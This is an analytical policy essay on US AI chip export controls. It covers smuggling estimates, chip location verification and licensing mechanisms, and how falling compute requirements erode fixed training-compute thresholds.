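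US officials began looking into Megaspeed in 2024. Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban* reports that the Commerce Department asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025 and that Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal no-sell list in June. Lau and colleagues cite a *New York Times* report that Commerce agents investigated for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, after which the case went to the Justice Department. The Commerce Department says it followed proper procedure. The department added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List on 23 November 2026, about 17 months after Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed.

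By then the case had become a political scandal, and it might have waited longer without the publicity.

Mint's *Megaspeed blacklisted by US over alleged Nvidia chip diversion to China* notes that nobody has established that Megaspeed diverted chips, and the company denies wrongdoing. The scope of the listing is also in dispute. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, noticed that BIS had left out the usual footnote extending such bans to foreign-made goods containing US technology. BIS replied that exporting any advanced AI chip to Megaspeed is now unlawful, wherever it was made. If BIS is right, the listing should prevent further purchases, but it does not recover any chips already diverted.

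### How many chips get through

CNAS's median estimate is that smugglers brought about 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024, but the true number could be anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI's newer estimate, from April 2026, is about 169,000 for 2024 and 280,000 for 2025.

The smuggled chips also got better between those years, so counting chips understates the change. Epoch AI therefore converts them into H100-equivalents, each with the processing power of one Nvidia H100. It estimates that about 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled through 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is roughly a third of all the AI computing power in China.

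Epoch AI estimated the number of AI chips smuggled to China in two ways. It first added up alleged diversions of chips from lawful supply chains, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases, Megaspeed and an alleged scheme involving employees of the server maker Supermicro, account for about nine-tenths of that total. It then adjusted for false allegations, chips that never reached China and undetected smuggling.

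The last adjustment, for smuggling that goes undetected, matters most. If investigators detect 80% of smuggling, 100 known chips imply a total of 125, but if they detect 10%, the total is 1,000. Epoch AI considers detection rates across about that range, with a median near 25%, and its central estimate from this method is about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

The other method starts from the black market inside China, where reselling these chips is legal. Epoch AI multiplied the likely number of sellers by the likely volume of each, allowed for sales that bypass those sellers, and arrived at about 700,000. It is encouraging that the two methods agree, but they share some of the same cases, and neither is an independent count.

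According to a September 2026 analysis in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, Chinese customs records show $3.8 billion in server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysian records show only $0.6 billion in server exports to China. A gap of more than $3 billion is hard to dismiss when investigators already suspect large-scale smuggling on that route, although trade statistics often disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third country.

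These figures show that the controls leak badly, but they still seem to have some effect. Smuggled servers can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, which buyers would be unlikely to pay if they could easily get enough computing power another way. A government can also weaken its own controls by approving sales. In about five months, BIS approved almost twice as many chips for China as Epoch AI estimates were smuggled in over two years. If Nvidia and AMD had delivered them all, one government's change of policy would have weakened the controls more than all the smuggling did.

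### Chinese substitutes

Restricting China's access to foreign chips matters less as its own chips improve. CNAS found that of the 22 notable AI models built exclusively in China by 2025 for which it had hardware information, only two were trained on Chinese chips. Early in 2026, however, the Chinese company Zhipu released GLM-5, which Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) describes as relying entirely on domestic chips while rivalling US models at coding. Hugging Face used a later version, GLM-5.2, to analyse the July attack.

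One model doesn't show that China can replace Nvidia's chips in the quantities Chinese companies want. CNAS attributes the demand for smuggled chips to their better performance, larger supply and more mature software. A developer can make up for slower processors by using more of them, but this requires more electricity and more connections between chips, and its engineers may have to rewrite software that already runs on Nvidia's chips.

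Huawei also can't sell as many usable AI chips as the number of processors it can obtain, because each one needs high-bandwidth memory. China probably makes processors faster than it can supply the memory for them, so memory is likely to limit production of Huawei's Ascend 910C in 2026. That makes South Korea's cooperation especially valuable for now, though it may become less valuable in 2027 and 2028 if CXMT, a Chinese memory maker, expands its production.

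Critics say that US controls speed up this substitution by guaranteeing Chinese chipmakers a market at home. Brookings argues that strict controls shut US suppliers out of the top end of the world's largest chip market and let increasingly capable Chinese chips take their place. The controls do give China a reason to switch to its own chips, but loosening them doesn't remove it. China restricted the H20 after the United States allowed its sale again, and it attached conditions to the H200 to protect its drive for self-reliance. The early controls may be part of why China adopted that policy, but offering to sell it better chips probably won't reverse it now.

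### Time for what?

The best argument for chip controls is that they slow China's AI developers during the years that matter most. Amodei made a version of this argument in January. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, likewise objected to the H200 decision, saying, "We are literally handing away our advantage."

The value of this delay depends on how soon AI becomes dangerous or decisive. The Brookings essay supported looser controls in February 2026 on the grounds that progress had levelled off and superintelligence was not imminent. If that were true, a few years' delay would cost US companies sales and achieve little. The premise has become less plausible, especially since the attack on Hugging Face five months later.

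Even a well-timed delay helps only if someone uses it to make AI safer. A chip rule aimed at China doesn't require any US developer to slow down, test its models more carefully or share what it learns. Under such a rule, a company with a two-year lead could use it for safety research or to build a more capable model sooner.

The Cairo Review essay also objects that US policy on AI and China has blocked progress towards an international safety regime, which can't work without China. It warns that if Beijing believes US companies are close to a decisive breakthrough with chips made in Taiwan, it might take action against the island that it wouldn't otherwise have considered. The controls have certainly damaged diplomacy, and have led China to restrict exports of rare earths and critical minerals. But "blocked" is too strong, because talks about AI have continued. In the week when the remote-access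 rule came out, The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported that China's commerce ministry was threatening countermeasures. A few days later, on the day the rule took effect, Xi Jinping and Donald Trump met in Shenzhen and, by the Chinese account, pledged greater cooperation on AI. That pledge is far from a safety agreement, and the two governments might have got further without the dispute.

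The US government designed these controls to preserve a lead, which is a different aim from making AI safe. Brookings cites the historian Chris Miller's account that the real cause of the 2022 controls was a judgement within the National Security Council that advanced chips would drive progress in AI. BIS still describes its mission partly in terms of "continued U.S. strategic technology leadership". Denying a buyer chips serves both aims if the buyer would have built something dangerous with them, but preserving the US lead doesn't make AI safe when the danger is in an American laboratory.

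The rules reflect the aim of keeping a lead. The January conditions limit China's share of computing power and protect supplies for US customers, but they don't require a buyer to explain how it will test its models for dangerous capabilities. The November rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, with an exemption if the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States and the supplier files monthly reports. An American company can import thousands of chips under that exemption, regardless of what it plans to train on them for its own use.

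## Locating and disabling chips after sale

BIS can refuse a licence before a chip leaves the seller, but it has few ways to learn where the chip goes afterwards. A government could extend its control by checking the location of chips after sale, or by requiring chips that slow down or stop unless someone keeps renewing their permission to run. Location checks are nearly ready for wide use, but a shutdown mechanism that a determined owner couldn't bypass is years away. Many foreign buyers also wouldn't want a chip that had one.

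### Measuring distance by delay

Satellite navigation is a poor way to find a chip. As Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains, GPS signals are too weak to get through the walls of a data centre, and they are easy to fake. The leading alternative relies on how long a chip takes to answer a message:

1. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a new random number, called a challenge.
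2. The chip signs the number with a secret key that it carries inside it, and sends back the result.
3. The server checks the signature, which identifies the chip, and records how long the round trip took.
4. No signal can travel faster than light, so the time sets a limit on how far away the chip can be.

Light covers about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre. If the round trip takes 12 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 6 of them travelling each way, so the chip is within 6 × 200 = 1,200 km of the server. It is probably much closer, because cables don't run in straight lines and the chip needs some time to sign. (If part of the route went by radio or laser through the air, where signals travel at nearly 300 km per millisecond, the safe limit would be 1,800 km.)

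Suppose a company in Johor, in southern Malaysia, has bought the chip, and the server is next door in Singapore. A reply within 12 milliseconds rules out mainland China, which is more than 2,000 km away. A reply after 25 milliseconds means the chip could be up to 2,500 km away, a range that includes part of southern China. But the connection may just be slow, so the server would try again. An owner can delay a reply to make a chip seem further away, but can't make a signal from Shenzhen travel faster than light.

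A successful location check proves that something holding the chip's key, normally the chip itself, was within a certain distance at a certain moment. But Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access to a chip might be able to extract its key. They propose recognising each processor by tiny differences in its hardware instead, and report re-identifying processors with up to 100% accuracy, though only in small tests.

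A location check doesn't show who is using a chip or for what. That is a large gap, because Chinese companies rent two-fifths of China's computing power, according to ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand*. In the same discussion, Chris McGuire points out that the November rule on remote access doesn't apply to data centres inside the United States. Chinese companies could therefore move their rentals from Johor to Northern Virginia, where the chips would pass a location check.

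The delay check also reveals little about a chip that doesn't respond. Avellar (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, notes that such checks offer little visibility while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. If 940 of a customer's 1,000 chips respond, the other 60 could be broken, in storage or in China. Avellar suggests using the check to detect anomalies and then ordering a video or on-site inspection. That would at least show BIS's small staff where to look, and it might have exposed the shortfall at Megaspeed earlier.

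In September 2026, Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) reached a similar conclusion in *Tracking AI Chips*, which compared the costs and benefits of location checks. According to CSET's summary, they found that pinging chips was more cost-effective than physical inspections, and that the best system would probably combine pinging with a small number of inspections.

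Pinging chips to verify their location is cheap. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, estimates that a software-only system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Transformer reports a higher estimate from the same institute of 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Even the top of that range is less than 3% of the $450 million that the Trump administration requested for the Bureau of Industry and Security in fiscal year 2027.

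### Licences that run out

Finding a smuggled chip doesn't stop it from working. Under offline licensing, a chip runs at full speed only while it holds a valid licence, which is a short piece of signed data. The chip doesn't have to be connected to the internet, since the owner can bring the licence in as a file. A typical scheme would work like this:

1. **Issue.** The chip generates a random number. The licensing authority signs that number together with an allowance of operations, and the chip checks the signature against a key that the manufacturer built into it permanently.
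2. **Count.** The chip deducts each operation it performs from the allowance.
3. **Expire.** The allowance reaches zero.
4. **Fall back.** The chip drops to a reduced speed. Its owner can still save work and run small jobs but can't usefully train a large model.
5. **Renew.** The chip generates a new random number and the owner asks for another licence. An old licence won't work again, because it contains the old number.

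A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second would perform about 2.6 × 10²¹ operations in 30 days of continuous work. An authority that granted this allowance could be sure that the chip would slow down after a month at full speed, or after two months at half speed. Smaller allowances would let the authority stop a chip sooner, but they would require more renewals, and a breakdown at the licensing office would affect honest customers more quickly.

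*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a design by the researcher James Petrie that spreads the counting and checking over thousands of small blocks on the chip. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand blocks would need fewer than 400 million, or less than 0.5% of the 80 billion on an Nvidia H100. The circuits would take up little room, but making them hard to bypass is difficult.

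Remote disablement usually means sending a chip a command to stop working. This is faster than waiting for a licence to expire, but the command has to reach the chip, and a smuggler can keep a chip off the internet. Under licensing, the authority can disable a chip by not renewing its licence. However, every lawful owner has to keep requesting renewals so that the authority can refuse the few unlawful owners.

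A government could also combine licensing with location checks by renewing a chip's licence only after confirming that the chip is in a permitted location. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that reliable location reports could allow sales to third countries to continue, because a government could deactivate any chips found somewhere forbidden.

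### How ready each control is

| Control | What it needs | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Location reports from cooperative owners | Nvidia's software on recent chips | Available now |
| Delay checks on exported chips in general | A firmware update and landmark servers | Demonstrated on the H100; perhaps six months to a year to deploy |
| Licensing that uses a chip's existing performance counters | New firmware and some added logic | Closest to existing chips, but weak against an owner who resists |
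| Licensing that uses purpose-built circuits | A new chip design | 18 months to 4 years of development, then about 4 years to spread |
| Disablement that holds against a state | A new design with strong protection against tampering | An open research problem |

Location checks could arrive much sooner than licensing because a manufacturer can, after sale, update a chip's firmware, the built-in software that runs its basic functions. Petrie told Transformer that, according to Nvidia's documentation, the company's processors already contain the key that location checks need.

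The estimates for purpose-built licensing add up to between five and a half and eight years. If chip companies started at the beginning of 2027, most of the world's AI chips would have the feature between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. Chips already sold without it would run unrestricted until they wore out or became obsolete. Ansari warns that chip manufacturing may stay concentrated enough for such controls only about as long as it would take to develop and spread them.

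### The owner has the chip

An AI chip is in the owner's building, where the owner can work on it in private for as long as necessary, whereas a bank can put its cash machines behind steel and visit them every week. If the chip's owner is a government, it can also assign a well-equipped laboratory to the task.

Current chips were not designed to withstand tampering by a hostile owner. Nvidia's H100 already counts its own operations, but Ansari notes that the counters were built for debugging and that firmware can access them. He considers them the weakest basis for a licensing scheme if the owner is hostile. O'Gara and colleagues, several of whom specialize in hardware security, list protection against well-resourced attackers, possibly including states, as an unsolved research problem.

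Avellar argues that a security measure helps if it makes evasion more expensive, even if a skilled adversary could evade it. This is convincing for smugglers, who want to make a profit and would have to spend money on each chip they moved. It is less convincing for a state that wants enough chips to train one very capable model, since it might pay almost any amount. The argument also depends on each chip taking separate work to defeat. If someone found a weakness they could exploit in every chip through software, the extra cost would almost disappear.

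Ansari proposes the more modest standard that tampering should leave evidence, much as international nuclear inspection relies on detecting violations. But inspectors then need access to the chips, which an owner who has agreed to inspections may grant and an owner hiding smuggled chips won't. If someone tampers with a location check, the regulator loses information and may notice the loss. Tampering with a licence lets the owner run the chip at full speed, and evidence found a year later doesn't undo what the chip has computed. A licensing scheme that a government imposes on an unwilling rival therefore needs much stronger hardware than one its users have accepted.

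### What Congress and Nvidia have done

The Chip Security Act, part of the defence-bill package, deals only with locating chips. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 would give the commerce secretary up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips going abroad, so that officials could tell whether anyone had diverted them (quoted in Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*).

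The secretary could choose from a wide range of mechanisms. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists facility inspections, statements by companies and location pings. Some of these would be much less effective than others. A smuggler's shell company can sign a false statement as easily as a false customs form, so a rule that accepted statements alone would change little. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, noticed that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections but doesn't say that they must be random. An owner who knows when the inspector is coming has time to rearrange the chips.

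As Infobae points out, none of this would let officials switch off a chip they had traced to China. Under an earlier draft, a later study would have assessed the feasibility of measures such as slowing chips down, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsors the act, wants to go further. He says that next year he will propose a law requiring advanced processors to have an operating licence and to verify it before connecting. His 2025 proposal also aimed to stop smuggled chips from starting up, but according to PC Gamer's *One US politician wants to add trackers to Nvidia's GPUs*, he claimed only that the tracking technology already existed.

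The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this." They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account.

But other evidence makes the industry's claim hard to accept for location checks. Engineers have demonstrated them on H100 chips, and Reuters reported that Google already tracks its AI chips across its own data centres for security reasons. Trade associations also asked for validation "at a global deployment scale" before any mandate. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, reasonably calls this a Catch-22, because nobody can test a system at global scale without deploying it. The same objections would be more convincing against remote disablement.

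On 30 November 2026, without waiting for the law, Nvidia announced that some foreign cloud companies that specialise in AI will have to run Fleet Intelligence, its software for monitoring large numbers of chips. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units, Nvidia's AI chips) and that the results will be available for Commerce Department audits. Nvidia will also check customers' sites after delivery.

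CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag, Nvidia vẫn tung ra cách* (2026) describes how the tool works. Each data-centre GPU has a digital certificate from manufacture. The software uses it to sign measurements such as power use, temperature and network delay, then sends them to Nvidia's servers. Nvidia and BIS can then compare the result with the site named on the export licence.

This is a useful test of the technology, but its coverage is still small. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate of the chips smuggled to China in 2024 and 2025 that is more than four times the number of GPUs Fleet Intelligence covers. Until now customers chose whether to install it, and companies that volunteer for monitoring are probably not the ones diverting chips. The government audits matter because Nvidia runs the servers that would reveal misconduct by its own customers, and in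 October it was still describing the known diversion of chips as insignificant.

### Would buyers avoid chips with a switch?

The main objection to these controls is commercial. According to Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill*, industry executives expect even mandatory tracking to discourage export deals, and trade groups say it would give Chinese competitors more of the world market. If that happened, the United States would lose sales and the control it was trying to strengthen, because it can't put conditions on chips that Huawei designs and sells.

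TRT World reported that China's top cybersecurity regulator questioned Nvidia about whether location features could serve as back doors, giving the United States hidden access to secure systems. Nvidia denied this, and has also said that its chips contain no kill switches and that building them would be a bad idea. A delay check needs neither a back door nor a kill switch, but a customer who distrusts Nvidia can't easily confirm that the software does only what the company claims.

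US law already denies Chinese buyers the best chips, and their government discourages them from buying the rest, so buyers with more choice, in places such as Malaysia, Brazil or the Gulf, are a better test of the objection. A location check would reveal little about these buyers that they hadn't already disclosed to the United States, since the export licence names the site. If they object, the most likely reasons are cost, inconvenience and the fear that tracking will lead to something more intrusive.

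An off switch raises a different concern, because a country that ran its hospitals, banks and ministries on licensed chips would depend on a foreign government's goodwill every month. Kellerman asks in *This Chip will Self-Destruct* whether the rest of the world can "stomach the risks". The June order that cut foreign nationals off from two of Anthropic's models gives other countries reason to hesitate.

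Still, buyers can refuse only if they have an alternative. Chinese chips are scarce for now, and a buyer who distrusts Washington may not trust Beijing either. The high price of smuggled Nvidia servers suggests that many customers would accept unpleasant conditions to buy them legally.

The US government could also make the conditions more attractive. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* proposes that officials certify chips with strong security features and tighten export controls only on chips without them. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that good monitoring could give manufacturers more customers, although they think governments would need extremely high confidence in it before rolling back existing controls.

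The objection is probably wrong about location checks and, in the short run, exaggerated about switches. But if most chips don't have a switch until 2032 or later, buyers will have had years of warning, and Chinese manufacturers will have had years to improve their products. Buyers also wouldn't have to give up American chips entirely. A government could keep its most sensitive work on chips without a switch and rent licensed ones for everything else, so another state couldn't shut down the uses it might most want to stop.

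### Sharing authority over the switch

One reply to the buyers' worry is to make sure that no single government controls whether the chips run. A chip's designers can do this cryptographically by requiring each licence to carry signatures from at least *k* of *n* keyholders. Stopping the chip then requires at least *n* − *k* + 1 keyholders to withhold their signatures.

If the United States and the buyer's government each hold one signing key, no licensing rule can protect the buyer and still let the United States disable the chips alone. If a licence needs both signatures, either government can stop the chips by refusing to sign, so the buyer is as exposed as before. If it needs only one, the buyer can renew its own licences forever and the United States cannot stop the chips.

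Supp three other countries joined the United States and the buyer as keyholders, and the chips needed three of the five signatures to keep running. The United States could stop the chips only if two others also refused to sign, and the buyer could keep them running only if two others agreed. This would answer much of the objection, because the buyer would no longer depend on one government's decisions. But the United States would lose the unilateral control that made the switch attractive, since the chips would stay on if the other keyholders thought it was exaggerating a danger.

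Before the first chip left the factory, the countries would also have to agree on who holds the keys, what conduct justifies refusing to sign a licence, how quickly they must respond in an emergency, and what happens to existing chips if a member leaves. They would also have to decide whether data centres in the United States need licences. If not, the arrangement would restrain buyers but not the country with the most advanced developers. Each country would accept these obligations in return for the others doing the same, so shared authority would be a negotiated agreement with a technical means of enforcement.

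Sharing the keys wouldn't remove the need to trust the hardware either. The buyer would want to be sure that the manufacturer hadn't hidden another switch in the chip or kept the power to change the rules through a firmware update. Ansari reports that Petrie and his co-authors recommend open-source designs for the security processor, which would let the buyer's engineers study the plans. The engineers would still need a way to confirm that the factory had followed those plans. The other keyholders would want to know that the buyer hadn't tampered with the chips after delivery, which probably means letting inspectors into the buyer's data centres.

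The United States could speed up the adoption of shared licensing by making it a condition of sale, and some buyers might accept because they had no better source of chips. It couldn't impose that condition on chips designed and made in China. Those would stay outside the system unless the Chinese government chose to join, which it would have little reason to do without a say over American chips in return.

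## How long limits on computing power last

Smuggling and Chinese chip production weaken chip controls by increasing China's supply of chips. Better software weakens the controls even if the supply stays the same, because each year developers need less compute to train a model of a given ability.

Some AI laws also use fixed compute thresholds. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) lists several, including the EU's AI Act, which requires safety evaluations of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and California's SB 53, which regulates developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. If legislators don't change these thresholds, developers will be able to train increasingly capable models without reaching them.

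### The arithmetic of a fixed limit

Suppose that training a model with some dangerous ability takes C operations today, and that the requirement falls by a factor e each year. After t years it is C/eᵗ. If C is 10²⁶, then after three years the requirement is:

- 10²⁶ / 3³ ≈ 3.7 × 10²⁴ if it falls 3× a year
- 10²⁶ / 6³ ≈ 4.6 × 10²³ if it falls 6× a year

In either case, a developer could match the original model without reaching the Californian or the European threshold.

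Many more people could also afford the run. Suppose a chip performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, roughly the speed of an Nvidia H100, and spends 40% of its capacity on useful work. In 90 days it contributes about 3.1 × 10²¹ operations. An H100 cost around $30,000 in mid-2025, according to If Anyone Builds It's *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, an advocacy website's sketch of a worldwide ban. The chips alone would then cost:

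| | Compute needed (FLOP) | Chips for a 90-day run | Cost of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 10²⁶ | about 32,000 | $960 million |
| After three years at 3× | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | about 1,200 | $36 million |
| After three years at 6× | 4.6 × 10²³ | about 150 | $4.5 million |

The cost of a given level of chip performance also falls by a factor of about 1.3 a year, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). Over three years that more than halves the last two costs, to about $16 million and $2 million. Few companies or governments can spend a billion dollars on the chips for one model, but a well-funded start-up, a large university or a successful ransomware gang could spend $2 million.

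The November rule on remote access, with its limit of about 750 H100s per data centre, would weaken in the same way. A 10²⁶ run needs more than 40 times that many chips, but an equivalent run would fit under the limit after about two years if efficiency improved 6× a year, or about three and a half years if it improved 3× a year.

This calculation assumes that everyone knows the best methods. Leading developers keep many of theirs secret, so most others would take longer.

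### How fast the requirement falls

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, fell by a factor of 44 in seven years, or about 1.7 a year. For language models, Ho, Besiroglu and others estimated in 2024 that the pre-training compute needed to reach a given level of performance had fallen by a factor of about 3 a year since 2012.

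Newer estimates are higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined results from 38 benchmarks to put 179 models on one scale of capability. They then assumed that

capability = k × log(compute) + b

where k is how much a model gains from extra compute and b is the quality of its algorithms and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, a developer can reach the same capability with exp(Δb/k) times less compute. Their central values are Δb = 0.297 and k = 0.168, and exp(0.297/0.168) is about 6. The weak point is k, which comes from only twelve models in three generations of Meta's Llama. With k from Llama 2 alone the answer is 4× a year, and from Llama 3.1 alone it is 20×.

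*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses a simpler method to estimate how fast the compute needed to reach a given capability falls. It was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers have drafted plans for halting advanced AI development. For each level of capability, the author plotted the models that had reached it with the least compute so far, and measured how steeply the line fell. The median rate was 16× a year and a weighted average was nearly 60×. The author's overall guess is 20×.

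That method can also mislead. At one capability level, it estimated progress at 30,000× a year because Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out about a week after Grok 3 and used much less compute. Most of that difference came from Grok 3 being an inefficient starting point, since nobody made that much progress in a week.

The two estimates differ partly because they measure different things. MIRI's measures the catch-up rate, or how quickly others can reach a capability with less compute once somebody has reached it. Ho and colleagues were more interested in progress at the frontier, where nobody has a stronger model to learn from, so they tried to exclude models trained on another model's outputs. Catching up is usually easier, since followers know the goal is achievable and can use existing models to produce training data. The catch-up rate is the relevant one for a government that restricts chips to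 keep a known capability from others.

In an online discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Rohin Shah, one of Ho's co-authors, argued that the method exaggerates even that rate, because developers increasingly tune models to do well on benchmarks and because the comparison leaves out computing done after training, which reasoning models do more of. But when he and the author each forecast how much the training compute needed for one capability level would fall over the following year, their answers were close, at about 13× and 20×.

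Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a later essay that reviews these estimates, gives a best guess of about 10×.

| Source | Estimated fall per year | Range | 10²⁶ FLOP after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and others, 2024 | 3× | 1.5–64× | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6× | 1–50× | 4.6 × 10²³ |
| Epoch AI | 10× | 2–50× | 10²³ |
| MIRI | 20× | 2–200× | 1.3 × 10²² |

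The ranges are so wide that the last column is only a rough guide. If the computing power needed for the same result fell 50-fold a year, by the third year a single chip could match today's 10²⁶ run in less than a month, which is hard to believe. If it only halved each year, the run would still need 4,000 chips. The evidence supports a fall of several times a year, enough to make a fixed limit obsolete within a few years.

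### Open weights and distillation

Someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it with far fewer chips than it took to train. A limit on training therefore keeps a capability from the public only until somebody publishes a model that has it.

Models trained with less computing power than regulatory thresholds can quickly match the benchmark scores of leading models. In the data behind *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress*, xAI's Grok 4, in July 2025, was the first model to score 65 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese open-weight model, reached that score less than three months later. Its developer used an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well below both the European and Californian thresholds. The real lag was probably longer, because the data omit closed models without a compute estimate, one of which may have reached 65 before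 Grok 4. A model can also match another on benchmarks and still be worse at real work.

A government that controls chips can still limit how many copies of an open-weight model people run. That would help if the danger were thousands of agents acting together, but it would do little to stop one person who wants help designing a pathogen.

Distillation trains a model on another model's outputs, which can transfer abilities without copying the weights. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early example that kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. Distillation may also help explain how DeepSeek came close to OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, within months and with less compute. MIRI's figure of 20× a year already includes such gains, so adding them to it would count them twice.

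A developer has some unilateral control over distillation, because a follower needs access to the stronger model and can't get far beyond it by training on its outputs. The developer can cut off suspicious customers or keep its best model internal. But if it sells the model's answers, customers can use them as training data.

### Training across many sites

A large training run is easy to detect only while its chips are in one place. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes two ways to spread them out. A big company can link several of its own data centres, or a community can pool its computers over the internet.

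Linked data centres are still easy to spot. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* gives the example of a 10-gigawatt training run spread across a dozen sites, each of which would need a large power supply. Epoch AI expects developers to build single multi-gigawatt sites first. Its *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) distinguishes these projects from training over the open internet, where the sites could be much smaller and harder to find.

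Rahman judges that large-scale training on dispersed hardware is feasible but costs more, and that the cost rises sharply at the largest scales. Rahman recommends countermeasures such as tracking chips, encouraging whistleblowers and requiring owners to register smaller clusters. Spreading out a training run makes it harder to detect but doesn't reduce the number of chips it needs. Controls on chip sales therefore still have some effect, as long as the run needs more chips than someone can quietly obtain.

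Better software keeps lowering the computing power needed to train a model of a given capability. *How to Catch a GPU*, a paper introduced in *Is a pause enforceable?*, considers whether every policy has a breakdown point, a size below which training runs are too small to police.

### What a delay is worth

Chip controls can still delay access to the most capable systems. Suppose a follower has a tenth of the leader's compute and can't get more. To match the leader's current model, it has to wait for better software to make up the difference. If software efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, that takes ln(10)/ln(g) years, which is 2.1 years at 3×, 1.3 years at 6×, and about nine months at 20×. By then the leader will probably have a better model, so the follower will still be behind.

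Whether limits on computing power make anyone safer depends on the danger. If models above a certain level can guide an amateur through making a biological weapon, the danger begins when the follower reaches that level, however far ahead the leader is. The limits delay this by a year or two at best, and governments have to use that time to prepare, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA.

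For other dangers, being ahead matters more. A bank with the best model can find and fix flaws in its software before a criminal with last year's model exploits them. A government worried that a hostile state will gain a military lead also benefits while that state stays behind. In both cases, the advantage lasts only while the leader keeps its model's weights private and the follower can't get enough chips to close the gap.

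Restricting chips might also slow software progress. Epoch AI cites experiments that compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design. The Transformer's advantage was 6.3× at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26× at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, so a developer with more compute gained more from the same invention. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* adds that researchers needed a lot of compute to develop and validate the biggest past advances. A follower with few chips would struggle to do that research, though it could still copy what others published.

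The rate could also increase. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers what would happen if AI systems took over AI research and each improvement sped up the next. Software might then advance so quickly that limits on hardware no longer mattered. Epoch AI thinks a shortage of compute would probably prevent the most extreme version of this, but its evidence is thin.

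### A global pause button

Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose a worldwide "Compute Pause Button" that would stop anyone from training a model with more than a set amount of compute. It combines eleven mechanisms, from export controls to hardware that counts a training run's operations and halts it at the limit. Another mechanism, model locking, has chips encrypt a model's weights during training so that nobody can run the model elsewhere without a key. This could delay a release or hinder a thief, but wouldn't stop the developer from misusing the model internally.

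The United States could start on much of this by itself, but would need other countries to make it global:

| Part of the proposal | What the United States could do alone | What it would need from others |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Refuse licences for chips that US law covers | Matching controls in other supplier countries |
| Checks on cloud customers | Require them of American cloud companies | The same checks by foreign companies |
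| Chip registry | Record the chips that American companies design | Production and sales records from foreign manufacturers |
| Production limits | Cap output at plants in the United States | Quotas that other chipmaking countries accept |
| Hardware caps and model locking | Require them in American chips | A trusted body to set the limits, and Chinese designers willing to build them in |

The hardware is also the least ready part. Al Ramiah and colleagues expect secure caps to take several years and model locking to take one to five years. The United States could ban large training runs at home much sooner through ordinary law, but the ban would pause only its own developers.

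Even a global pause would have to adjust its compute limits as software improves. Al Ramiah and colleagues accept that any fixed threshold would soon be out of date, and suggest lowering it when a model reaches a given level of performance with less compute than before. By then, however, somebody has already trained the more efficient model. Each reduction would also bring smaller training runs under the rules, so inspectors would have more people to watch.

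AI would keep improving while a cap on compute was in place. Ho and colleagues estimate that frontier models have been improving by about 0.55 units a year on their scale, and that better software alone would add around 0.3 units a year if training compute stayed fixed. A cap might therefore slow progress by a little under half, although their range for the software contribution runs from 0.1 to 0.5.

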